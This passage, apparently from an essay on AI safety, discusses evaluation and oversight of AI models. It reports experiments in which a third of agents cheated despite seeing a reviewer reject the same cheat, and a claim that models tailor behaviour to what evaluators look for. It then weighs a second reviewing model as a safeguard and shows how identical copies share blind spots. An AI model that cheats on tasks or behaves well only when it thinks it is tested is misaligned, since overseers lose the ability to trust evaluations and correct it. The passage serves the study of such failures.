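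The ability to recognise a trick does not always prevent cheating, and it can also help a model notice a test. In one of Vaid's experiments, a third of the agents cheated even though they could see that a reviewer had rejected the same cheat. Christiano says models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

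Human reflection works partly because it happens later, away from the temptation, and often with a friend's advice. The nearest equivalent for a model may be a second model that reviews a proposed action without reading the message that prompted it. Suppose 2.8% of attacks fool the first model and the second misses 5% of bad actions. About 0.14% of attacks would get past both if their errors are independent, but close to 2.8% could still succeed if the second model is a copy that misses the same attacks.
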